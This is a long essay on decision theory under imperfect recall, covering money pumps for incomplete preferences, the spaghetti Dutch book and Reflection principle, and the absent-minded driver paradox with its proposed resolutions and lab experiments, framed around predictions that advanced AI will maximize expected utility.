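At offer 4 the agent might accept or refuse, because a dollar's difference doesn't make it prefer either the egg or the album. If it refuses offer 3, it therefore risks paying for an album that it could have had for free by accepting. The only other possible result of refusing is keeping the egg, which is no better than the album, so a cautious agent accepts offer 3. At offer 2 its choice is then between the egg with $2 less and the album, and again it might choose either. At offer 1, paying $1 rules out the risk of paying $2, and the other possible result of refusing, the album, is no better than the egg with $1 less. So the agent pays $1, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

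An agent that remembers earlier offers and follows Thornley's rule doesn't need such caution, and it is free to refuse offer 1. If it refuses the free album, it won't later pay for the album, and if it refuses to pay $1 for the egg, it won't later pay $2.

Two copies that share an account can lose the same dollar without forgetting anything. One copy swaps the account's egg for an album. The other, unaware of the swap, pays a dollar to exchange the album for an egg. Neither copy has taken anything worse than an option it turned down itself, so both have followed the rule. To protect the account, the rule would have to cover every option that any copy has turned down, and the copies would need a shared log. Even a shared log would not help if the account held one egg and one album and both offers arrived at the same moment.

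### Do money pumps assume a bad memory?

Readers of Gustafsson's book have objected online that its arguments seem to assume agents without memory. They ask why an agent, even one with cyclic preferences, couldn't look over the whole decision tree, pick an ending in which nobody has pumped it, and refuse every trade that leads elsewhere. They are objecting to separability, the principle that the rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach.

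Gustafsson rejected this reading in a reply to Thornley. He argues that even if the agent remembers the egg, the memory gives it no reason to refuse A− at offer 2, because it can no longer have A, and A− is no worse than the album. He adds that a wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify Thornley's rule, since an agent could also avoid them by having complete preferences.

That is a reasonable defense of a claim about rationality. But Thornley is arguing against a prediction about AI, which depends on the different premise that advanced artificial agents will *in fact* choose without regard to options they have passed up. Thornley finds this easy to doubt, because an agent that considers those options is safe from these pumps and never has to act against its preferences. Even if Gustafsson is right that the rule is irrational, a trained system might follow it anyway.

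The complaint about memory misidentifies the assumption, but it is partly right. An agent that satisfies separability makes the same choice whether or not it remembers the options it passed up. An agent that can't remember them, and has nothing to replace the memory, has to choose that way even if rationality doesn't require it. Thornley's doubt about separability doesn't help such an agent, so the completeness pump is a better argument against forgetful agents than against those with good memories.

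Under the rule, each option the agent turns down limits what it will accept later. After giving up the egg for the album, for example, it acts as if it preferred the album to A−. Once it has turned down enough options, it behaves like an agent with complete preferences, although its final ranking depends on the order of the offers. Wiping its memory removes these limits, so it again behaves like an agent with incomplete preferences.

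### Holdings and notes as a substitute for memory

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed a different rule, which Thornley discusses: trade only for something you strictly prefer to what you have now. An agent that holds either the egg or the album keeps it. In both trees above, the agent would refuse every offer and pay nothing. To follow the rule, it needs to know only what it currently owns. The rule also protects the two copies, because both can look in the account.

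An agent like this has path-dependent preferences: what it will accept depends on how it got to where it is. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth recalls arguing that nobody can exploit a market of utility-maximizing traders, even though the market itself doesn't maximize a utility function. Because the market is path-dependent, the preferences implied by its behavior have gaps. Past trades make some traders richer, which gives their preferences more influence over the next trade. Even if all the traders lost their memories, their account balances would still reflect those past trades.

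Thornley points out that an agent following Wentworth's rule can miss a sure gain. Suppose the agent holds the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. It refuses the first swap, so it keeps the egg but never gets the dollar. Training that penalized missed gains as well as losses would therefore work against the rule.

An agent's holdings also don't record options it never held. Suppose someone turns down a job at $60,000, and later has to choose between the same job at $59,000 and a different job that they can't rank against it. They have neither job, so if they have forgotten the first offer, nothing in their current situation gives them a reason to avoid the job at $59,000.

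An agent that forgets earlier trades can avoid the pump by keeping a written note of the options it has turned down. The note can be fairly short, because an agent with transitive preferences only has to list the best of these options. If it has refused both the egg and the egg with a dollar less, it only has to list the egg, because anything worse than the second is also worse than the first. A reliable note lets the agent distinguish decision points it would otherwise confuse, so for this purpose the agent no longer has imperfect recall. But a trader who can delete or alter the note can start the pump again.

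A designer could also build in a fixed ranking, with the album always above the egg. This needs no record of earlier trades and doesn't sacrifice certain gains, but an agent that acts on a fixed ranking of everything behaves as if its preferences were complete. So an agent without a record has a reason to satisfy completeness.

### A certain loss with nothing wrong with the preferences

In the egg trades, the agent had a gap in its preferences, and forgetting removed its protection. Forgetting can also cause a guaranteed loss by itself. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, discusses an example from the philosopher William Talbott. Someone eating spaghetti for dinner knows that they will later forget this and remember only that they have spaghetti on 10% of evenings.

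Suppose the diner is now 99% sure that the dinner is spaghetti. A bookie sells them a ticket for 99 cents that pays $1 if it is. Once the diner has forgotten the dinner, they value the ticket at 10 cents and sell it back at that price. They have lost 89 cents, whether or not the dinner was spaghetti. If the bookie instead sells the ticket for 98 cents and buys it back for 11, the diner expects to gain from each trade and still loses 87 cents.

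The diner can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms throughout. Only their information changes between dinner and afterwards. Their tastes stay the same, unlike those of Strotz's impatient consumer. At both times they prefer more money to less and maximize expected utility.

A diner who finds a ticket with a price of 99 cents on it can infer that the dinner was probably spaghetti, and shouldn't sell the ticket for 10 cents. So the diner must also forget the purchase, and the later offer must not reveal what the dinner was. The bookie can, for example, make the same later offer after every dinner, paying the diner 10 cents to issue a new ticket on which the diner owes $1 if the dinner was spaghetti.

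| Dinner | Buys a ticket for 99¢ at dinner | Issues a ticket for 10¢ later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti (10% of evenings) | yes | yes | −89¢ |
| Something else (90%) | no | yes | +10¢ |

Averaged over all evenings, the diner comes out a tenth of a cent ahead. The loss is certain only once the spaghetti is on the table. This holds more generally. Suppose an agent forgets, but never faces the same decision twice, and accepts only bets with an expected gain of at least zero given everything it knows at the time, including the fact that somebody is offering the bet. Each bet then adds at least zero to the agent's expected total as judged at the very start. A total with an expected value of at least zero can't be a loss in every possible case. (The accounting is harder if the agent may face one bet an unknown number of times.)

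So a forgetful expected utility maximizer is safe from money pumps when judged from the start, but not when judged from a later moment when it knows something it will forget. An agent that remembers and updates its beliefs correctly is safe from both points of view.

Two copies with a shared account can lose the same 89 cents if one sees the dinner and buys the first ticket while the other, which hasn't seen it, issues the second. An agent can also lose money without losing any memories. In a case from Frank Arntzenius that Briggs also discusses, a coin toss decides whether monks take a traveler to Shangri-la through the mountains or by sea. If they go by sea, the monks will replace the traveler's memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. A traveler who goes through the mountains keeps their real memories and knows the route while walking it, but on arrival they will be only 50%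 sure of it, because they would have the same memories either way. They might buy a ticket that pays $1 if they went through the mountains for 99 cents along the way, then sell it for 50 cents in Shangri-la.

### Seeing the loss coming

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argue that Dutch books spread over time don't work, because agents will foresee them and decline the first bet. Briggs finds Brian Skyrms's reply compelling. The spaghetti case shows what determines whether Levi and Maher's objection succeeds.

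If the bookie will only buy back a ticket that the diner already holds, the diner can avoid the loss by declining the first ticket. Declining doesn't help if the bookie will make the later offer anyway, because the diner will still issue a ticket for 10 cents after forgetting. At dinner they are 99% sure that this will cost them a dollar, so they expect to lose 99 − 10 = 89 cents. Buying the first ticket at 99 cents is a fair bet that turns this expected loss into a certain one. If the first ticket were a penny cheaper, a diner who foresees everything would have a reason to buy it.

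Foresight can give the bookie another way to make money. Suppose the later price will be 11 cents, so the diner will definitely want to accept. At dinner, the bookie offers to cancel the later bet for 50 cents. The diner pays because they expect to lose 88 cents otherwise. They could keep the 50 cents and turn down the bet later, but they can't rely on themselves to do that, because by then it will look like a good bet. The sophisticated chooser in the die tree paid $1,000 for a similar reason, but that agent violated independence, while the diner pays without violating any axiom. A trustworthy note with the word "spaghetti" on it would solve the problem, and at dinner it would be worth up to 88 cents to the diner.

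### Incoherence and self-doubt

The spaghetti case is well known as a counterexample to a principle called Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Write Cr₀ for the agent's degrees of belief now and Cr₁ for those at some later time. Reflection requires that

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

Under this principle, on the supposition that you will later believe A to degree r, you should believe A to degree r now. The diner would have to be only 10% sure of having spaghetti while looking at it. Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book argument, but Michael Rescorla reports in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that most philosophers find the principle implausible because of counterexamples like this.

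Van Fraassen's Dutch book works even if the agent isn't sure to forget. Suppose the diner thinks there is a 50% chance of forgetting, whatever the dinner is. The bookie adds a side bet on whether the diner will forget, and calls off the first bet if the diner remembers.

| Bet | Forgets, spaghetti | Forgets, not spaghetti | Remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. On spaghetti at 99¢, off if the diner remembers | +1¢ | −99¢ | 0 |
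| 2. On forgetting, at even odds | +44.5¢ | +44.5¢ | −44.5¢ |
| 3. Issues a ticket for 10¢ after forgetting | −90¢ | +10¢ | no bet |
| Total | −44.5¢ | −44.5¢ | −44.5¢ |

In general, if the agent now believes A to degree n on the supposition that it will later believe it to degree r, and gives that supposition a probability d, its total is d(r − n) in every case. Here that is 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.99) = −0.445 dollars. Briggs replaces Reflection with a rule that allows for expected mistakes:

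Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is how far the agent expects its later belief to depart from what the evidence would support. For the diner, D is 0.10 − 0.99 = −0.89. Since r − n equals D, the bookie's guaranteed profit is the size of that expected departure times the probability d. The Dutch book is in effect a measurement of how much damage the agent expects forgetting to do.

This raises a problem for conditionalization, a more popular principle. It requires an agent that learns E to set its new degree of belief in A equal to its old degree of belief in A given E. The Dutch book for conditionalization has the same three-bet structure as the one for Reflection, so it is hard to see why anyone should trust the Dutch book for conditionalization and dismiss the one for Reflection.

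Briggs answers by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. Believing both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because they can't both be true. Believing that you *have* two such beliefs is self-doubt, and that belief could easily be true. Briggs's test takes the bets that the agent's actual beliefs support and checks how they would pay out in every possible world, including worlds where the agent has different beliefs. If the bets lose in every world, the agent's beliefs are incoherent. If they lose only in worlds where the agent's beliefs support making them, the agent may just be self-doubting.

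A diner who thinks they may forget, but in fact will remember, has beliefs that support bets 1 and 2 but never bet 3, and loses 44.5 cents. Had they forgotten after eating spaghetti, the same two bets would have won them 45.5 cents. Because the bets can win, the diner is only self-doubting. Briggs thinks there is nothing wrong with this self-doubt, because people who expect to lose their memories ought to doubt their later beliefs, and have to obey Reflection only if they are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence.

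Briggs is less lenient about the forgetting itself. A diner whose confidence actually drops from 99% to 10% has failed to conditionalize, which Briggs counts as incoherence over time, though of a kind that is sometimes unavoidable or even advisable. *Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that Briggs's test for coherence is too strict and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. If the test fails, we must again ask whether to distrust all Dutch books spread over time, including the one for conditionalization.

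The outcome of this dispute matters little for the argument about AI. Even if the forgetful diner is incoherent in Briggs's sense, the incoherence is between their beliefs at two times, and their preferences at each time still satisfy the axioms. In the coherence argument, a guaranteed loss is a sign that an agent has violated an axiom, but a forgetful agent may suffer one only because it forgets.

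Pressure to avoid losses therefore needn't push a forgetful system toward expected utility maximization. It might instead lead the system to keep better notes, or to stop betting on matters where its records are poor. A diner who has forgotten and refuses to issue a ticket for 11 cents is turning down a bet that has positive expected value by their own estimate. This closely resembles Wentworth's rule of sticking with what you have, and it costs only a cent per evening on average if the bookie comes every evening. However, an outside observer would find it hard to distinguish this diner from an expected utility maximizer who suspects that the bookie comes only after the diner has eaten spaghetti.

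## The absent-minded driver: a best plan that looks wrong when carried out

The spaghetti diner lost money because they forgot something they had known at dinner. In the best-known example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a driver picks the best available plan, arrives where he knew he would, and then calculates that a different plan would be better. He has learned nothing unexpected and forgotten no fact about the world that he knew when he made the plan. Tewolde and colleagues still use the case as a standard example of imperfect recall.

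### The plan made at the bar

The driver is sitting in a bar, planning his way home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a dangerous part of town and the second leads home. If he takes neither, he spends the night at a motel at the end of the road. He knows that the exits look alike and that, at either one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

```
first exit
├─ leave ................ disastrous area   0
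└─ continue
     second exit
     ├─ leave ........... home              4
     └─ continue ........ motel             1
```

Both exits belong to one information set, so his plan has to give the same instruction for both. He can't get home by following a fixed instruction, since always leaving gives him a payoff of 0 and always continuing gives him 1. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he gets home one time in four and reaches the motel one time in four, so his expected payoff is ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25.

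More generally, let p be the probability that he continues at an exit. The value of the plan is

V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3. So the ex ante optimal plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit.

### The calculation at an exit

Suppose the driver cannot randomize. His best plan is then to continue, which takes him to the motel. When he comes to an exit, he reasons that under this plan he passes both exits, so he is equally likely to be at either. Leaving now seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets for continuing.

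If he acts on this calculation, he always leaves at the first exit, because that is where he first makes it. He is then certain to get 0, when keeping to the plan would have guaranteed him 1. He might notice that a driver who reasons like this never reaches the second exit. But then he must be at the first exit and should continue. The reasoning is circular, because a driver who continues at the first exit does reach the second.

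Randomizing gets rid of the circle but not the conflict. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3. He reaches the first exit on every drive and the second on two drives in three. Over many drives, he is therefore at the first exit three out of every five times that he is at an exit, so he believes with probability 3/5 that he is there now. He then asks which value of p would be best for the rest of the drive, including this exit and any later one:

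3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4(1 − p) + p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This is highest at p = 1/3. Changing p from 2/3 to 1/3 seems to raise the value of the remaining drive from 1.6 to 1.8. But when the driver plans at the bar, p = 1/3 is worth only 1, the same as driving straight to the motel.

The calculation is biased towards leaving because it counts the second exit twice. The expression 4p − 3p² already includes that exit as a place the driver may reach later, and the other term adds it again as a place where the driver may already be.

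Adopting p = 1/3 from the start wouldn't help, because his beliefs at an exit depend on his plan. If he plans to continue with probability q, he reaches the second exit less often when q is small, and his belief that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + q). The value he wants to maximize at an exit is then

[(4p − 3p²) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q),

which is highest at p = 2/3 − q/2.

| Planned chance of continuing (q) | Belief that this is the first exit | Chance he now prefers (p) |
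|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 4/9 |

A plan survives only if the driver still prefers it at an exit. This requires q = 2/3 − q/2, so q = 4/9. That plan is worth

4 × 4/9 − 3 × (4/9)² = 16/9 − 16/27 = 32/27,

or about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the optimal plan. So the equivalence that holds under perfect recall fails in both directions: the only optimal plan is not dynamically consistent, and the only dynamically consistent plan is not optimal. If the driver expects to end up with the consistent plan, it would be worth paying up to 4/27 at the bar for a device that made him keep to the optimal one.

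A driver who can randomize loses only on average. But Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a problem in which the best plan involves no randomizing and the loss is certain. The agent makes choice D once or twice, without knowing whether it has made it before, and may then make choice E without knowing how it got there:

```
D
├─ right ................ 0
└─ left
     D again
     ├─ left, then E:  left pays 1, right pays 0
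     └─ right, then E: left pays 0, right pays 3
```

Always going left yields 1, more than any other plan, including randomized ones. At D, an agent following this plan thinks it equally likely that it is there for the first or the second time. Going right at both D and E therefore seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5. An agent that switches as soon as this looks better gets 0.

So this agent, like the spaghetti diner, can satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still take a sure loss. It could have avoided this loss just by not recalculating.

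### No new tastes and no news

Strotz's impatient consumer abandons plans because their tastes change, but the driver wants the same things at the exit as at the bar. He also learns nothing new when he reaches an exit, because he was certain all along that he would reach one. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that nothing happens between planning and acting except that the time to act arrives.

They see a conflict between two principles that look reasonable but that the driver can't both follow. One is that someone who has chosen the best plan has no reason to reconsider it unless their information or tastes change. The other is that at every moment one should do whatever has the highest expected utility given one's beliefs.

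The conflict doesn't depend on thirding, the rule that gave him the belief of 3/5. Thirding gives more weight to drives on which he visits more exits. A rival rule, halving, keeps each possible drive's original probability and divides it equally among the exits visited on that drive. Under halving, the driver with the optimal plan is 2/3 sure that he is at the first exit. He still wants to change p, but to 5/12 instead of 1/3.

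Even a driver who isn't considering changing his plan values the trip differently once he is on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), describes an observation by Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern. At the bar, 4/3 would be a fair price for giving up the trip. At an exit, a driver following the optimal plan would refuse that price, because he then thinks the trip is worth 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 1.6.

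The same reply turns the puzzle into a test for software. A program calculates the driver's plan and runs at every exit. Before carrying out its recommendation, it lets him type Y to accept, or N to replace the program with one that always continues with some other fixed probability. The program passes if he should type Y whatever the alternative, as one would expect of a rational program. If the program recommends the optimal 2/3, however, N has the higher expected payoff at the exit for every alternative between 0 and 2/3. For example, switching to a program that continues 1% of the time has an expected payoff of 1.61 at the exit, against 1.60 for accepting, although the expected payoff of that program calculated at the bar is only about 0.04. Only a program that continues with probability 4/9 passes the test for every alternative.

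Many who responded to the puzzle tried to show that the conflict isn't real, often by limiting what the driver may treat as under his control at an exit. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) also concludes that the danger of abandoning the plan is "only apparent". Piccione and Rubinstein remained unconvinced that any one resolution was correct.

### Why Savage's framework does not fit

The driver could also escape the conflict by rejecting the second principle. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest a reason it might not apply at an exit. Leonard Savage's theory is a standard foundation for expected utility with subjective probabilities. In it, a state of the world describes how things are, independently of what the agent does, so the expected utility formula uses the same beliefs about the states for every act.

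"I am at the second exit" isn't a state in Savage's sense, because its truth depends on what the driver did at the first exit, where he followed the same instruction he is now reconsidering. The probability that he is at the second exit is 0 if he always leaves, 2/5 under the optimal plan (p = 2/3) and 1/2 if he always continues. When he calculated that p = 1/3 was best, he was still using beliefs that made sense only for p = 2/3.

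Letting his beliefs change along with p doesn't solve the problem. He would then maximize 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. Seen from the bar, this plan is worth about 1.28, more than 32/27 but still less than 4/3. It falls short because he is now maximizing an average over the exits he visits, and leaving early reduces the number of exits in that average.

None of this arises when the driver chooses a plan at the bar, because the relevant states are the possible results of his randomizing device at each exit, and they don't depend on which plan he picks. So Savage's objection applies to the step from having a utility function to maximizing expected utility afresh at every decision, not to using expected utility to choose plans. Piccione and Rubinstein call committing to the ex ante optimal plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", although they don't claim to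 know how to resolve the paradox.

The prediction that advanced AI will maximize expected utility is therefore ambiguous for an absentminded system. One system might choose the best plan and carry it out, while another recalculates the rest of the drive at every exit until its plan and beliefs are consistent. Even with the same utility function, the first continues two-thirds of the time and the second four-ninths.

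### Forgetting a fact

As in the coin tree, an agent's best plan can look wrong later even if the agent is not absentminded and only forgets a fact. Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 2, which Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, call the match-nature game, has the same shape as that tree but unequal payoffs:

```
chance move, half each way
├─ left  (the agent sees it)
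│    ├─ stop ................ 2
│    └─ go on, then name a side   [M]
│         ├─ "left" ......... 3
│         └─ "right" ........ −6
└─ right (the agent sees it)
     ├─ stop ................ 2
     └─ go on, then name a side   [M]
          ├─ "left" ......... −2
          └─ "right" ........ 4
```

The agent has forgotten the chance move by the time it reaches M. Its best plan is to stop after left, go on after right, and name "right". This plan is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. The opposite plan is to stop after right, go on after left, and name "left", and it is worth 2.5.

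Suppose chance moves left. The plan now yields 2, but going on and naming "left" would yield 3, so the agent would want to switch to the opposite plan. An agent that started with the opposite plan would want to switch to the first one if chance moved right. Halpern and Pass note that no plan looks best to the agent at both points.

It might seem that the agent should simply change its plan whenever chance moves left. Li and Wang (2015), in *From rules to runs*, work out that this would be worth 3.5, more than any plan in the game. But it would require the agent to name different sides at M depending on the chance move, although it supposedly can't tell these cases apart. It would have to remember changing its plan, and that memory would tell it which way chance had moved. If it forgets the change as well, it goes on after left and then names "right", as originally planned:

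| What the agent does | After left | After right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the best plan | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Changes its plan after left and remembers | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Changes its plan after left and forgets | −6 | 4 | −1 |

Li and Wang blame the confusion on two different uses of information sets. An information set can describe the information that the rules of a game give a player, or what the player actually knows while playing. A player who remembers their own choices may know more than the rules provide.

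An agent might be able to pass on an instruction without passing on the fact behind it. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a battlefield where an officer sees the enemy and can't describe its position to the artillery, but can still tell them whether to fire. In the match-nature game, such an instruction would be enough to get the 3.5. The decision tree doesn't specify whether the agent can send one.

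Even carrying out the original plan takes some memory. In the match-nature game, an agent that has forgotten its plan can work it out again at M, because only one plan is best. In the coin tree, two plans tie for best, and an agent that can't remember which one it adopted doesn't know what to guess. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent in that position might stop regardless of what it sees. In the coin tree this would yield 2, compared with 2.5 for either of the best plans.

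### When the best plan stays best

Under perfect recall, an agent can improve its plan at one information set without making it worse anywhere else. In the match-nature game it can't, because naming "left" at M helps if nature moved left but loses 6 if nature moved right.

Proposition 2 in Piccione and Rubinstein gives a condition that rules out such clashes for agents that are not absentminded. Whenever the agent can't tell two decision points apart and the paths to them separated at a chance move, the agent must have passed through the same information sets on both paths. If this condition holds, a plan is ex ante optimal if and only if it is dynamically consistent.

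The match-nature game violates the condition because one path to M goes through "saw left" and the other through "saw right". The kind of memory involved is called occurrence memory, which means that the agent must remember everything it observed but may forget what it did. Kline (2005) explains it in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*.

For example, suppose an agent puts a key in the left or right drawer, forgets which, and later opens one drawer. It gets 2 if it puts the key in the right drawer and finds it there, 1 if it does the same with the left drawer, and 0 if it opens the wrong one. The best plan is to use the right drawer both times, and the agent never has a reason to abandon it. Forgetting doesn't cause a conflict here because the agent's own choice determines where the key is. A nonrandom plan settles that choice, so the agent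 never needs one instruction that works for both locations.

When the condition fails, a bad plan can also look fine at every step. In a case with the same structure as one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent receives a red file and a blue file in random order. When it opens one, it can't tell whether it has already processed the other. The payoff is 2 if it stops at the first file it opens, 1 if it processes both, and −1 if it processes one and then stops.

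The best plan is to stop at whichever file the agent opens, which is worth 2. But suppose the agent plans to process both files. When it opens one, it thinks there is an even chance that this is the second. Stopping therefore seems to be worth ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5, less than the 1 it gets for carrying on. Changing its instruction for the other file doesn't help either. So the agent keeps following a plan worth half as much as the best one, and given that plan, it is right to think that stopping now would be a mistake.

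Kline's *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002) proves that the equivalence holds under a weaker condition than occurrence memory, called a-loss recall. Under this condition, the agent may also forget things it observed, but only if it also forgets some action of its own that distinguishes the cases it confuses. Whenever a-loss recall fails, there are payoffs for which the optimal plans differ from the dynamically consistent plans.

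### What people do at the exits

Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation predicts that people at an exit will leave more often than they planned to. To test this, an experimenter has to make people forget. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, showed students road maps for five seconds each while also giving them a letter-matching task. Each map appeared twice, once for each exit. But when planning, subjects could only choose to leave at both exits or continue at both. At the exits they could vary their choices, so the plans and the later choices weren't properly comparable.

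Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, fixed this by having 144 students in Jena choose probabilities at both stages. For each map, a student filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". In the planning stage, a new draw from the same urn decided the move at each of the two exits. In the action stage, each map came up twice among 144 rounds, and the student filled a new urn each time. Students had no time limit, but there were so many similar maps, in four colors, that individual maps were hard to remember.

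Unlike Piccione and Rubinstein's driver, the students always made a second choice, which had no effect if the first draw had already taken them off the road. This changes the beliefs a student should have, but the prediction for the driver's payoffs is still that someone who planned to continue with probability 2/3 should now want 1/3.

For half the students, a map's first appearance always governed the first exit. For the other half, the computer decided at random which choice applied to which exit, so remembering a map didn't help them work out which exit they were at. Levati and colleagues call the first version induced absentmindedness and the second imposed absentmindedness. In each version, half the students also had to guess which exit they were at and bet on the guess.

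Ten of the payoff combinations had the best outcome at the second exit. For all ten, students in each of the four groups were less likely, on average, to continue in the action stage than in the planning stage. Of these 40 differences, 37 were statistically significant at the 10% level and 35 at the 5% level. Students continued 69.0% as often as they had planned to with induced absentmindedness, and 85.1% as often with imposed absentmindedness.

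One combination paid 0, 40 and 10, which is the original driver's problem multiplied by ten. The optimal chance of continuing is again 66.7%.

| Group | Planned chance of continuing | Chance chosen at the exits |
|---|---|---|
| Induced, with guesses | 78.0% | 44.4% |
| Induced, without guesses | 76.6% | 53.4% |
| Imposed, with guesses | 74.1% | 69.4% |
| Imposed, without guesses | 80.0% | 76.2% |

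Where memory couldn't help, the gap was only four or five percentage points, and it wasn't statistically significant in the group without guesses. Students in all four groups had planned to continue more often than was optimal, so in the imposed version their later choices were closer to the optimum than their plans.

The induced version exaggerates the effect because students knew that first appearances came earlier in the session, so they reasonably left more often as it went on. But in the imposed group without guesses, the chance of continuing also fell by about 0.09 percentage points per round, or roughly 13 points over the stage, even though students could learn nothing about the exit from the round number. Since every student did the planning stage first, some of the gap could be a general drift towards leaving.

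The students may instead have departed from their plans because they acted on guesses about which exit they were at. In the imposed version, students' guesses were no better than a coin toss, yet those who guessed the second exit were more likely to leave. With the driver's payoffs, they continued 59.4% of the time, compared with 74.8% for those who guessed the first exit. Levati and colleagues conclude that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people depart from their plans when they can't tell the exits apart, but weaker evidence that they do so because they make the driver's calculation.

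## Ways to make a forgetful agent's choices agree with its plan

When the driver recalculates at an exit, he assumes that a new probability of continuing will apply at this exit and any later one, but that he followed his old plan at any earlier one. Most proposed solutions replace this assumption.

### Choosing for one exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox once we are careful about what the driver controls. At an exit, he can decide what to do there but not at the other exit, "where he isn't". He also knows that he would reason the same way at the other exit. He can coordinate his two choices only at the bar, before he sets off.

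Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same idea in their original paper, partly after discussions with Robert Aumann, and called it the modified multiself approach. It treats the driver at each exit as a separate self that takes the other self's behavior as given. Suppose the plan is to continue with probability 2/3, so that the driver believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first exit:

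| Choice at this exit only | If it is the first (3/5) | If it is the second (2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue | ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

Both choices are worth 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. In the earlier calculation, switching to p = 1/3 seemed to gain him 0.2. That gain came entirely from cases where he is now at the first exit and would leave more often at the second, but his present self doesn't control what he does there.

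No other plan passes this test. If he planned to continue with probability 4/9, which is the dynamically consistent plan, continuing just this once would be worth 28/13 and leaving only 16/13. The approach also prevents the certain loss in the problem with choices D and E, where always going left yields 1. An agent that goes right at D just once, and otherwise keeps to the plan, gets 0 whether this is its first or second time there.

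The result depends on thirding. Under halving, the driver assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. Leaving is then worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so he would rather continue for certain.

Whether the driver's choices can agree with his plan also depends on randomization. If he has to pick a fixed action, he will want to depart from any plan, because planning either action makes the other look better. Aumann and colleagues suggested that the case without randomization isn't particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein disagree, arguing that rationality concerns choice from a given set of options, which may not include tossing a coin.

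A program can easily produce random numbers, but it needs a new one at each exit. If the memory wipe also resets its random number generator, it will draw the same number twice and do the same thing at both exits. The plan of continuing with probability 2/3 is then worth 2/3, less than the 1 the program would get by always continuing.

### Redrawing the problem

Itzhak Gilboa argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) that no path in a decision tree should cross the same information set twice. In his version, the driver becomes two agents with the same interests, and chance determines which of them is at the first exit. Each agent acts at most once, so neither is absentminded.

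An agent that has to act can now work out where it is by ordinary conditional probability. It had a 1/2 chance of being first. It also had a 1/2 chance of being second, but in that case it acts only if the other agent continued. If the other continues with probability 2/3, the chance of being first is

½ / (½ + ½ × ⅔) = 3/5,

the same as under thirding. The only equilibrium in which both agents follow the same rule is to continue with probability 2/3. The economist Barton Lipman concluded that this solution and the one from Aumann and colleagues differ in form but agree in substance, as Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, report.

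Piccione and Rubinstein point out that Gilboa's game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Half the time the leaver comes first and they get 0. Otherwise they get home and receive 4, so the average payoff is 2. Neither agent can do better by changing strategy alone. The driver can't achieve this average, because his two selves can't take different roles. Gilboa therefore has to require the two agents to behave alike to match the original problem.

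Battigalli starts from the premise that an agent uses its plan both to decide what to do and to form beliefs later about its own past choices. If the agent notices no departure from the plan, it assumes that there was none. In the match-nature game, where the best plan is to go on only after right, an agent that goes on after left will therefore conclude at M that chance moved right, and name the wrong side. Battigalli considers the case even clearer when the agent is a team, because a teammate at M would take the decision to go on as a signal.

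Under Battigalli's test, an agent may reconsider its present action and what it would do in situations its plan never leads to. It may reconsider the latter because arriving in such a situation would reveal that the plan had changed. Suppose an agent can stop and get 1, or go on and then choose between 0 and 2. It plans to stop, and to take the 0 if it goes on. Changing either instruction alone doesn't help, so the plan passes the modified multiself test. It fails Battigalli's test because the agent can change both instructions together, going on and taking the 2.

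Every ex ante optimal plan passes Battigalli's test, but so do some inferior ones. In the match-nature game, the opposite plan passes although it is worth 2.5 and the best plan is worth 3. For the driver, the test is the same as the modified multiself approach, because his plan reaches every decision point where he might want to change his action.

In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz accepts that the driver ranks plans differently once he is on the road, but denies that this gives the driver a reason to abandon the plan he chose at the bar, where he compared rules for both exits. When the driver reaches an exit, he may already have passed the first one, and then it is too late to follow a different rule at both.

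Joseph Halpern's solution is to assume that the driver reconsiders his plan only at the first exit. The driver then knows where he is, so his calculation is the same as at the bar, and 2/3 is again best. Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption hard to make sense of. A driver who wants to change his plan can perhaps infer that he is at the first exit, since he would have changed it at the first opportunity, but a driver who is happy with his plan could be at either exit.

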